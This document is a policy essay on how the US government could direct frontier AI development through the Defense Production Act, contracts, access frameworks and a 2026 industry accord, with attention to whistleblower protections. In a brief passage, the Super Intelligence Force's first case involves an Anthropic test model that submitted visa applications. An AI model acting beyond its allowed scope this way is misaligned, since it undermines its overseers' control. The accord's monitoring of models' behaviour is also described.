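Bostrom also argues that global shareholding would distribute influence more equally than an American project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they shared control of a national project equally and everyone else had none, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the figure for global stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is still extremely unequal. The 0.96 figure understates the inequality of a secret national project, since ordinary Americans would have little influence over a program they knew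 nothing about. However, global shareholding would do little to prevent misuse, because shareholders can't vote against something the company has hidden from them.

The model could also lose some of its transparency. Bostrom lists "added scrutiny and whistleblower provisions" among the drawbacks that companies see in selling shares to the public. To ease such concerns, regulators might waive some rules, or a company could list its shares in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda to minimize disclosure. Either step would weaken one of the best reasons for preferring the model. Bostrom would also let the government vet technical staff to prevent espionage, and accepts that fast progress might require very close ties between company and state. In an emergency, open global investment could start to resemble a government-led AGI project.

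Adam Thierer rejects state control more broadly in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). Thierer opposes both outright ownership and "soft" forms such as equity stakes, arguing that officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support, which would reduce competition and threaten free speech. Thierer prefers broad-based taxes and rules that apply generally.

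Competition helps accountability somewhat, because a rival may expose a problem that a company hides, and an employee who objects can find work elsewhere. But competition hasn't made the companies open. The researchers who told Harris and Harris that they couldn't speak to the government worked in the private sector.

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, has also warned against nationalization and called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax", as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. From the left, Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI is designed to cheapen labor and concentrate power, and that nationalizing it would not change this. That may be too pessimistic, since public owners could use AI differently. But the article is right that a new owner could inherit the same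 means of control, and employees would still need someone to tell if the new owner abused it.

### The plans compared

| Plan | Who controls the project | What secrecy it involves | Who may object inside | Whom staff may tell outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness (forecast) | Government leads, probably through a joint venture with companies | Extreme vetting, constant monitoring, secure workplaces, less freedom to leave | Relies on existing norms, such as generals refusing illegal orders | Expects Congress to provide checks, without a specific route for staff in the main argument |
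| Harris and Harris (recommendations) | Public-private partnership, probably under the Energy Department | Intense vetting, monitored communications, reviews of personal devices, remote sites | Researchers, with whistleblower protections and a duty to report | Government overseers and national security officials |
| Soft nationalization (forecast) | Companies, under growing government control | Could include clearances, classified research and travel limits | Depends on the controls that officials choose | Possibly government inspectors or liaisons |
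| AI 2027 (scenario) | OpenBrain, later with a joint company-government committee | Tight security; the company removes some potential whistleblowers | Staff protest, but with uncertain protection | The press learns through a leak |
| Forethought (recommendations) | Prefers several projects; wants safeguards against a coup if there is only one | Strong security, with access shared among independent parties | Relies largely on rules and audits to stop one person from taking control | Favors stronger oversight by the executive and legislature |
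| Hastings-Woodhouse (recommendations if the government centralizes) | Government, with a binding civilian-led safety board | Strong protection of model weights, with full access for the board | Technical staff, through a dissent channel and emergency pauses | Potentially a special inspector general, with stronger whistleblower protections |
| Bostrom (alternative to nationalization) | Companies with global shareholders, under government regulation | Ordinary corporate secrecy, possibly with government vetting | Depends on company governance | Regulators, with whistleblower rules that vary by how and where the company lists its shares |

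## How the Defense Production Act could bring AI companies under government direction

Most plans for a government AGI project leave private companies to do the work and assume they will cooperate. If a company refused, many officials would first think of using the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel it. Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, a few months into the Korean War, to get metal, machinery and munitions to the military. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, and lawyers had to work out how a law written for factory orders applies to a language model.

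The Defense Production Act does not give the president the power to take ownership of an AI company. The original act let the president seize property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. When President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, government lawyers dismissed the act's seizure procedure as too cumbersome in a crisis and relied on the president's constitutional powers instead. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman.

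The Defense Production Act gives the president considerable power over a company even if it stays private. The Congressional Research Service, in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), describes the current powers under three titles. Title I covers compulsory orders and the allocation of goods, Title III covers loans, purchases and other financial help, and Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers. A company can turn down a loan, so Title I matters most for bringing an unwilling developer under government direction.

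### Priority for government orders

Under Title I, the president can require a company to fill certain defense orders, called rated orders, before those of its other customers. A rated order for AI would get the government the same product that everyone else gets, only sooner, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. Agencies regularly use rated orders to buy military supplies, including software, and the legality of these orders is well established.

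Commerce Department regulations set two ratings, DO and DX. DO orders come before unrated orders, and DX orders, which the Pentagon's leaders reserve for programs of the highest national priority, come before both. Orders with the same rating rank equally. A company that accepts a rated order generally has to pass the rating on to its suppliers, so a rating on a data center can also give priority to orders for its chips and cooling equipment.

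Suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 AI chips. It has sold the use of 60,000 to unrated customers and 30,000 to an agency with a DO order, and 10,000 are idle. The Pentagon then places a DX order for 80,000 chips over the same period.

| Who has the chips | Before the DX order | After the DX order |
|---|---|---|
| DX customer | 0 | 80,000 |
| DO customer | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Unrated customers | 60,000 | 0 |
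| Idle | 10,000 | 0 |

The provider uses its idle chips first, then takes all 60,000 chips from the unrated customers and the remaining 10,000 it needs from the DO customer. If it could buy more chips in time, or if the orders fell in different months, no customer would have to give up chips.

The unrated customers in this example could include an AI company training a model. Many developers rent computing power from cloud providers, so the government could stop a company's work without sending it an order. The company might then find it easier to join the government's project than to wait for chips. This is probably the most practical way to centralize AGI development under the DPA, and it relies on the part of the act that courts are least likely to question.

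The displaced customers would struggle to get compensation from the provider, because the act shields companies from liability for damages caused by obeying a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This is fair to the provider, which had no choice, but it also means fewer lawsuits that could reveal what a secretive program is doing.

A DX rating loses its value if officials grant it too freely. The congressional commission wanted DX ratings for items throughout the "artificial intelligence ecosystem". If every AI company's chip orders had one, they would all rank ahead of orders from hospitals and car makers, but no AI company would have priority over another. Officials who wanted one project to win would have to give the rating to fewer companies.

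### Compelled contracts and allocation

The president can also force a company to accept an order if the president finds it capable of doing the work. A separate clause lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary for national defense. During the Korean War, the government used this power to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. Rozenshtein also cites its use during the coronavirus pandemic to redirect medical supplies and vaccines.

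A president might try to use the allocation power to reserve the newest AI chips for approved developers. The act lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption and hardship. Officials could make these findings about advanced chips without much difficulty, since buyers already compete fiercely for them.

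It is much harder to predict whether a court would accept the result. Rozenshtein relies on James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who found that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Judges have therefore had few chances to define its limits. Baker compared the power's broad wording to language that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching." An AI company that challenged an allocation order would be bringing an expensive case with an uncertain outcome.

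Refusing outright would be risky too. Anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order can face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on data centers, but the prison term might deter a chief executive. Rozenshtein thinks a company would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order.

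### Information gathering

In October 2023, President Biden used a milder part of the DPA on AI companies: Title VII, which lets the government collect information about industry. His Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on their training of the most powerful models, the results of red-team tests (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and their protection of model weights. The main threshold for reporting was a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Some Republicans called even this an overreach, and President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

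The Defense Production Act power behind Biden's order remained after the order ended. It lets officials issue subpoenas, inspect a company's premises and take sworn testimony. A later administration could use these tools to uncover a dangerous model that a company was hiding. They would do less to expose misuse by the government itself, because the information goes to the executive branch.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

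Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon accepted restrictions on the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, including bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, all of the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Rozenshtein, Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic wanted to keep restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had also agreed for classified work.

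The disputed wording affects how easily someone could later report misuse. An engineer who sees the model sorting through millions of Americans' messages can point to a broken rule if the contract bans mass surveillance. If it allows any lawful use, the engineer has to show that the surveillance is illegal, which is much harder. Agencies can lawfully buy a lot of personal data from commercial brokers, for example, and the engineer is unlikely to know where the data came from or what legal advice the agency received.

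Hegseth also had a reasonable point, since elected governments don't usually let a supplier decide which lawful military operations its product may support, and a company could change its restrictions at a bad moment. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI. That would be better than leaving them to either side, though Congress had not done so when the ultimatum arrived.

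### Changing the terms or retraining the model

Rozenshtein's analysis depends on what the government would have demanded. It might have asked for the same model without the contract's restrictions, or it might have ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing the uses the contract prohibited.

The government has a decent argument for using the Act to change only the contract. Claude would keep the same weights and abilities, so officials could say they were buying an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it does not offer unrestricted Claude to anyone. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer whom Rozenshtein cites, thought neither side had a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein judged that the breadth of the allocation clause, which refers to conditions in sweeping terms, arguably favors the government.

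The Commerce Department's regulations normally let a company reject a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. But the department can override both exceptions, so the administration that placed the order could also remove the company's grounds for refusing it.

Retraining is a bigger demand, because the company would have to make a model it had never made before. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe they can force companies to accept contracts for products the companies don't ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly. The act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, so the government could describe retraining as a service. This reading isn't absurd, but it would extend a law for getting supplies delivered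 to cover redesigning them.

Courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of great economic or political importance to show that Congress clearly granted it. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The DPA gives the government a stronger case in one respect, because Congress plainly meant it to give the president some control over industry. That argument becomes weaker the further an order goes beyond early delivery of an existing product.

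The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government the authority it wanted. The DPA expressly gives the president power to compel production, so the Pentagon would start from a stronger legal position than the FBI did.

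Apple's case also suggests a practical limit. In 2016 some of its engineers told reporters that they might quit rather than write the software. A company can't retrain a frontier model if the few people with the skills to do it leave.

Forced retraining would also raise a free speech question. If choosing how a model responds is a form of editing, an order to remove its objections to mass surveillance could compel the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the First Amendment protects some decisions about what an algorithm shows people, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. Nobody knows whether it covers training a language model. A company that lost this argument might have to build whatever a president ordered, including a version that favored the president's interests over the law.

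### What the Pentagon did instead

Anthropic refused, and the government did not carry out the DPA threat. Instead, DW reported, Trump ordered federal agencies to halt their contracts with Anthropic, and the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk". Defense contractors then had to certify that they did not use its models in their work for the Pentagon. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment identified a rarely used procurement statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, as one legal basis for the government's actions.

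A DPA order would have treated Claude as essential to national defense, whereas the new label treated it as too dangerous for the military's suppliers to use. Rozenshtein pointed out this contradiction before the deadline passed.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the government used two designations, and the courts reached different results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26. Semafor noted that the Pentagon could still hire other companies and did not have to use Anthropic. Two weeks later, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation before it but agreed to decide the case quickly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

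Lin issued a fuller decision in August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had penalized it without first giving it a fair chance to respond. Axios's *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also observed that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after labeling it a risk, which a department that truly feared sabotage would be unlikely to do.

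Despite the ruling, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, announced in early September that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). On September 25 the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation it was reviewing (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

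Neither court decided what the DPA allows, because the government never issued an order under it. Lin's free speech ruling concerned punishment for criticizing the government, not whether training a model counts as speech. The next AI company threatened with the DPA will have little more legal guidance than Anthropic had in February.

An AI company will now have more reason to be afraid of refusing the government, because Anthropic kept its restrictions but lost access to military work and had to spend months in court. Baker remarked that merely having a power can be enough for the government to get results "through consultation without invoking the law". Congress would find such private consultation difficult to examine, and most employees might never hear of it.

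### Whether staff could quit or speak out

The DPA does not let the government force people to keep their jobs. Its clause on priority orders covers contracts "other than contracts of employment". The government can therefore use the clause to make a company serve the Pentagon before its other customers, but not to make an engineer work at that company instead of elsewhere.

The DPA offers little support for Aschenbrenner's prediction that researchers on a government AGI project would have less freedom to leave. A government lawyer might argue that the president can allocate researchers' labor as a "service", because the exception for employment appears in the clause on priority orders but not in the one on allocation. That argument would be weak, because the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude and a court would want much clearer language before letting a president assign civilians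 to employers.

A DPA order would still make quitting harder in other ways. The company would have to deliver on time no matter who left, so managers would press key people to stay, perhaps with large bonuses. Anyone who quit would also remain bound by any secrecy agreement they had signed.

The act itself imposes no general duty of secrecy on a company's employees. Officials generally may not publish information they collect under Title VII if the company asks for confidential treatment or the president considers the information confidential, and a person who willfully breaks this rule can face up to a year in prison. The rule mainly protects companies' business secrets from government disclosure. It does not forbid an engineer to say that their employer has received a rated order.

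An engineer working under a compulsory order might still have to keep the work secret. Employers have their own confidentiality agreements, and the government can attach the order to a classified contract, whose security terms would bind the engineer along with the engineer's clearance. Officials decide separately whether to compel work and whether to classify it. They could order a company to train a model for the government and leave the work unclassified, or classify the work of a company that had volunteered.

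The act also doesn't give employees a way to report misuse of what they have produced. An engineer who learned that officials had obtained chips under a false claim of military need would have to rely on general whistleblower laws. The Defense Production Act Committee, a group of officials from across the government, does report to Congress on the use of Title I. But the House Financial Services Committee and the Senate Banking Committee oversee the act, and their members, who know about industrial policy, might have no access to a classified AI program. The intelligence and armed services committees are more likely to have access but don't oversee the act.

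### Expiry and reform

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. The powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, but in September Congress passed a stopgap spending law, H.R. 6500, that moved the date to December 11, 2026 (section 2004; Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the bill on September 2 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

No further extension of the DPA appears to have become law by early December. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward a package that would combine another stopgap with the annual defense policy bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The White House had suggested funding the government through March 31, while some Democrats preferred an end date in February (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid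 US government shutdown looms*). Funding agencies would not by itself renew the DPA, so the next law would need a separate section to do that, as September's did.

If the deadline passed without an extension, the president would lose the power to issue new Title I orders or demand information under Title VII. A few parts of the act have no expiry date, including the liability shield and the rules that let companies make government-sponsored voluntary agreements with some protection from antitrust law. The Pentagon would also keep an older power from the 1948 draft law, which lets the president place compulsory orders for military goods and take over the plant of a company that refuses. That provision covers "articles or materials" from plants, mines and similar facilities, so it fits a chip factory better than a language model.

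A long lapse seems unlikely, because presidents of both parties find the DPA useful. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for the 2027 fiscal year. In October the Trump administration said it would use DPA money to increase fuel refining (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*). That same month, in *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) criticized the act as a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that rests on an ever-wider idea of national defense. An order to an AI company would fit this pattern, although the case for treating AGI as a defense matter is much stronger than the case for treating cheaper gasoline as one.

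The main reform proposal is H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but nobody had introduced a matching Senate bill by mid-August, when the Congressional Research Service published its overview. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January.

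The bill's most important change for AI companies is to Title I, which currently lets the president use priority orders whenever they seem "necessary or appropriate" for national defense. The bill would also require a national emergency declared by the president, a declared natural disaster, or a public health emergency. A failed contract negotiation alone would then not be enough to justify a threat like the one against Anthropic.

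The new condition might not restrain a determined president much. Presidents declare national emergencies on their own authority and often extend them for years. The president might not need a new declaration if a court accepted an existing emergency about foreign technology as sufficient. Still, the law on emergencies requires a president to publish each new declaration and send it to Congress, so lawmakers and reporters would at least have a public document to ask about, even if the orders that followed were secret.

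H.R. 7688 would also make the executive director of the Defense Production Act Committee responsible for coordinating priority orders across the government, and require agencies to develop a single, consistent system for them. The bill would raise the cap on the DPA fund's unspent balance from $750 million to $2 billion and limit the use of the act to buy shares in companies. It would require the president to notify Congress about large loans even in an emergency, but would no longer require Congress to pass a law approving certain large purchases and subsidies.

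None of the main changes listed by the Congressional Research Service concerns secrecy or employees who report misuse. When Congress next renews the act, it could require officials to tell the intelligence and armed services committees about any compulsory order for a frontier AI model, even if the order is classified. It could also give the company's employees a protected right to tell those committees if the government used the model for anything other than the order's purpose. Because the DPA keeps expiring, lawmakers have regular opportunities to attach such conditions to a power that presidents want to keep.

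## Government control without ownership: contracts, accords and access decisions

During 2025 and 2026, federal officials gained considerable influence over frontier AI through investments, contracts, a voluntary pact and a say in which customers could have new models. They did this without buying a company or issuing a compulsory production order. Some of these methods leave so little in writing that an employee who suspected misuse would struggle to name the rule it broke.

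### Outright seizure

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation", usually the market value. But a president needs legal authority to do it. In April 1952 President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the steel industry, and the companies sued. Less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black found no basis for the seizure in either the Constitution or an act of Congress.

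Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. In 1947 lawmakers considered letting presidents seize plants to stop strikes but decided against it, so Truman was in the weakest position. A president who seized an AI company might be in the same position. Congress repealed the DPA's lapsed seizure power in 2009, as Press (2026) notes in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*.

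Congress could pass a new law, but the government would still have to pay. Much of an AI company's value lies in trade secrets such as model weights and training methods, and the Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former engineer at a frontier AI company, writing as jhallard, puts such companies' valuations at about 25 times revenue. At that multiple, a company with $40 billion in annual revenue would cost about $1 trillion.

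The same essay argues that coercion would backfire even if the government had all the legal power it wanted. In its scenario, the Pentagon forces Anthropic to train away Claude's refusals. Employees stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves. Three or four important people leave within about a month, probably beginning with senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. Investors and customers lose confidence, the government has to rescue the company, and it ends up controlling a developer that has fallen behind its rivals.

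jhallard acknowledges that the scenario is invented, and the argument gets weaker as AI takes over more of those people's research. The argument is more convincing about who would leave first. Alignment researchers are among the employees best able to notice that officials have had a model altered for a bad purpose, so their departure would also make such alterations less likely to be noticed.

One advantage of seizure for accountability is that it's hard to hide. Truman announced his seizure of the steel mills on radio and television, and steelworkers knew the government was in charge even though the companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills. When the government uses quieter methods, employees may not know it is in charge.

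### Shares and contracts

Since mid-2025 the Pentagon has been buying shares in its suppliers. It took 15 percent of MP Materials, a critical minerals company, and in January 2026 it announced a $1 billion stake in L3Harris's missile business. Press argues that these purchases are probably unlawful. The White House budget office had asked Congress for explicit authority, and Congress never granted it.

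Officials have cited the Defense Production Act, which lets the president "make provision" for purchases of industrial resources. Press reads those words as covering contracts for goods and services, and notes that the president has not given Congress the written notice the act requires. The Pentagon has also cited a fund for strengthening the defense industry. In December 2025 Congress listed the permitted uses of that fund, which did not include buying shares. The Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would allow some stakes through a different office, with limits on their size and on which industries qualify.

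Press describes no government stake in a frontier AI developer. The closest is the government's holding in the chipmaker Intel, which came without a board seat. At U.S. Steel, the government holds a "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A similar share in an AI company could let the president block it from releasing a model or from refusing to build one.

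Owning shares adds little secrecy in itself, and the Pentagon has publicized its purchases. The greater danger is that officials who want the company's value to rise may not welcome a report that would lower it. Press thinks this conflict of interest could let competitors challenge contracts that the Pentagon awards to companies it partly owns. Such a lawsuit might reveal documents that no employee could safely release.

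Contracts give officials more influence over the work itself. A classified contract comes with instructions on what the company must protect, so one team might train a commercial model under ordinary confidentiality rules while another adapts the same model for a secret network. The first team may not know how the second is using its work.

Defense contracts have usually included a clause requiring the company to tell employees about their whistleblower rights. But the Pentagon also buys AI through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules. OpenAI's $200 million award in June 2025 was one of these. The standard clauses don't apply to such agreements automatically, so an engineer would have to see the agreement to know which clauses it included, and the company might not show it.

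Companies that depend on contracts also have a reason to please officials in other matters. Tucker reported that in the same weeks that the White House was working with AI developers on secret safety measures, technology companies were pitching ideas to keep getting federal contracts.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission gives the government a more direct role, because the Energy Department runs it. Trump created it in November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, which he opened by declaring that America is in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*, 2025). The energy secretary must "establish and operate" a computing platform that draws on the national laboratories' supercomputers (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The department also had 120 days to catalog datasets suitable for AI research (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump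 Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*).

Much of this work is ordinary science that researchers will publish. But the laboratories include Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design nuclear weapons and have long run open and classified computers on the same sites. If officials wanted to make part of the mission secret, they would already have the buildings, guards and cleared staff. Most people at the laboratories work for the contractors that manage them, so the mission has both federal and private employees, who are covered by different rules on reporting wrongdoing.

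### Who may use new models

The government's strongest influence over frontier AI so far has been over who gets access to models after companies build them. This influence began with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2, 2026.

The order told several agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary arrangement with AI developers. It works in three steps:

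1. The government tests a model's hacking abilities against classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it is powerful enough to be a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).
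3. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners who get early access.

Giving defenders a head start makes sense because a model that is very good at finding software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. The order also bars reading these provisions as authorizing mandatory licensing.

By July the arrangement looked less voluntary. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, described a CNBC report that the administration was dictating who could use certain models. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic had been choosing the users of its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar program called Daybreak. Both companies now needed government approval for their partner lists under a federal program called Gold Eagle. The White House maintained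 that companies took part voluntarily.

If CNBC's sources were right, the June order can't be the legal basis, because it authorizes only cooperation. Officials would need some other power, or companies might have agreed because they feared the consequences of refusing. Anthropic had reason to fear them, since the Pentagon had threatened it with the DPA a few months earlier.

The agencies finished their framework by the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework is unclassified, but officials have kept it from the public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft.

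An unclassified document that officials keep private can be worse for accountability than a classified one, because the safeguards against improper classification don't apply to it. Reporters could request the document under the Freedom of Information Act, but exemptions for business secrets and internal deliberations might cover much of it.

Suppose an official approves early access for a political donor's company and rejects a better-qualified rival. An employee who manages the partner list at an AI company might notice this, but probably couldn't tell whether the decision broke the framework's rules, because few people have seen them and the official could say the reasons were classified.

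The order itself wouldn't help this employee, because it contains no channel for individuals to report problems and no protection against retaliation. It mentions insiders only as a risk, in a provision that makes the government's access to models subject to "insider-risk," nondisclosure and other requirements. Its closing section, like those of most executive orders, creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government or its officials.

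The order also leaves gaps in what the government would examine. Its benchmarks cover hacking, so a model that was unusually good at surveillance or political persuasion might not qualify. The 30-day period depends on a planned release, so a company that kept its best model for internal use, as staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed, might never have to show it to the government.

The NSA helps defend American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and it could have a powerful hacking model for up to a month before the companies that need to fix their software get it. The order calls for limits on how the government uses a model during that time. Because the framework is secret, an NSA employee or company engineer who thought someone had exceeded those limits might not be able to find out what they were.

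### The order and accord on "super intelligence"

On September 29, Trump signed an executive order and an accord that are less important for AGI than they sound. The order tells US agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026) and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the term (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). That definition could matter later. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI broadly (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026), and a law that used the term this way might cover a spam filter as well as a system that outperforms every human expert.

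The accord is a separate and more substantial document, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies promised. Each company would monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, and a separate internal team would check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would examine the controls, and an independent board committee would receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixed any problems.

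Under this arrangement, a safety engineer whose manager ignored a bad test result might find the internal team or the auditor more willing to listen, and the board committee would have a duty to follow up. But none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, gives employees a right to contact the auditor or the committee, or protects those who do. The companies could add that right and protection without waiting for Congress.

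The accord would be less useful against misuse by the government, because its controls concern dangerous or disobedient models. The board committee might learn about misuse from an employee, but directors can't investigate a federal agency, and they might hesitate to accuse a customer that also influences who may use their products.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force's charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is also the director of national intelligence, a position that lets him affect whether intelligence employees' complaints reach Congress. The other members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

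The Force's leaders warned AI companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", Stan reported. Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will also lead a working group on the September accord.

This pressure might help some employees. A manager who does nothing about a report of a dangerous model now risks trouble with the government, so the company has a reason to listen to its staff. But Emil Michael's planned incident reporting system could easily miss an official who misuses a working model through an authorized account, since that involves no breach, hack or jailbreak. Even if a company reported such misuse, the report would go into a system built by a Pentagon undersecretary, which would be awkward if the misuse happened at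 the Pentagon.

The Force plans to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). AI companies' employees are not listed as a separate group. The best opportunity to include them may be the risk report that the Force has commissioned from the president's science advisers, because one of its three subjects is "model control and accountability". The advisers could reasonably read this as covering the people who control a model as well as the model itself.

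### Pressure on the government's own evaluators

The Commerce Department evaluates AI models through a center now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November the Associated Press reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

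The center belongs to the executive branch, so some contact with the White House is normal, and a president deciding how to respond to a dangerous model needs to hear from the people who tested it. This arrangement is worrying because it is informal. With a written order, staff would know whom they answer to, and Congress or an inspector general could ask to see the order. If a White House aide instead calls an evaluator and suggests softening a finding, there may be no record of the call, and the evaluator may not know whether the suggestion was an instruction.

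If the center isn't independent, employees at AI companies could also be less willing to bring it their concerns. An engineer who distrusts both their employer and the Pentagon might otherwise go to the government's technical evaluators, but would be less likely to do so if they thought the White House would quickly hear about it.

### Whether this is already a government-led project

No step the government has publicly taken amounts to a government-led AGI project. The September order changes vocabulary, the accord leaves companies in charge of their own controls, and the Super Intelligence Force makes policy. The Pentagon's shares are in suppliers of minerals and missiles, and its known AI contracts mostly buy access to models that companies would have built anyway.

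The Genesis Mission is organized most like a government-led AGI project, since a federal department operates the computers and chooses the goals, but those goals are scientific discoveries rather than AGI. The access decisions have the most similar effect, because they give officials influence over some of the most capable models in the world, although companies still decide what to train and how.

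The government could combine these pieces without a new law. It might sign a classified contract with one developer to train a more general model, supply some of the computing power through the national laboratories, and use its influence over partner lists to keep everyone else from using the model. That would be a government-led AGI project, whatever officials called it, and many of the people working on it might not learn that their jobs had changed. Legal protections for them should therefore apply whenever the government directs the work, even if no president has announced a project.

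## The secrecy duties that staff would take on

An engineer at a private AI company can work under heavy government influence without owing the government any duty of secrecy. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that in June Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a directive barring foreign nationals from using them, and that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the Trump administration approved. The engineers who built these models still owed secrecy mainly to their employers.

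Suppose an AI company takes a classified contract to adapt its model for a secret Pentagon network and asks one of its engineers to join the team. Over the next few months, the engineer will sign several documents, and some of the promises in them last for life.

### When officials can classify AI research

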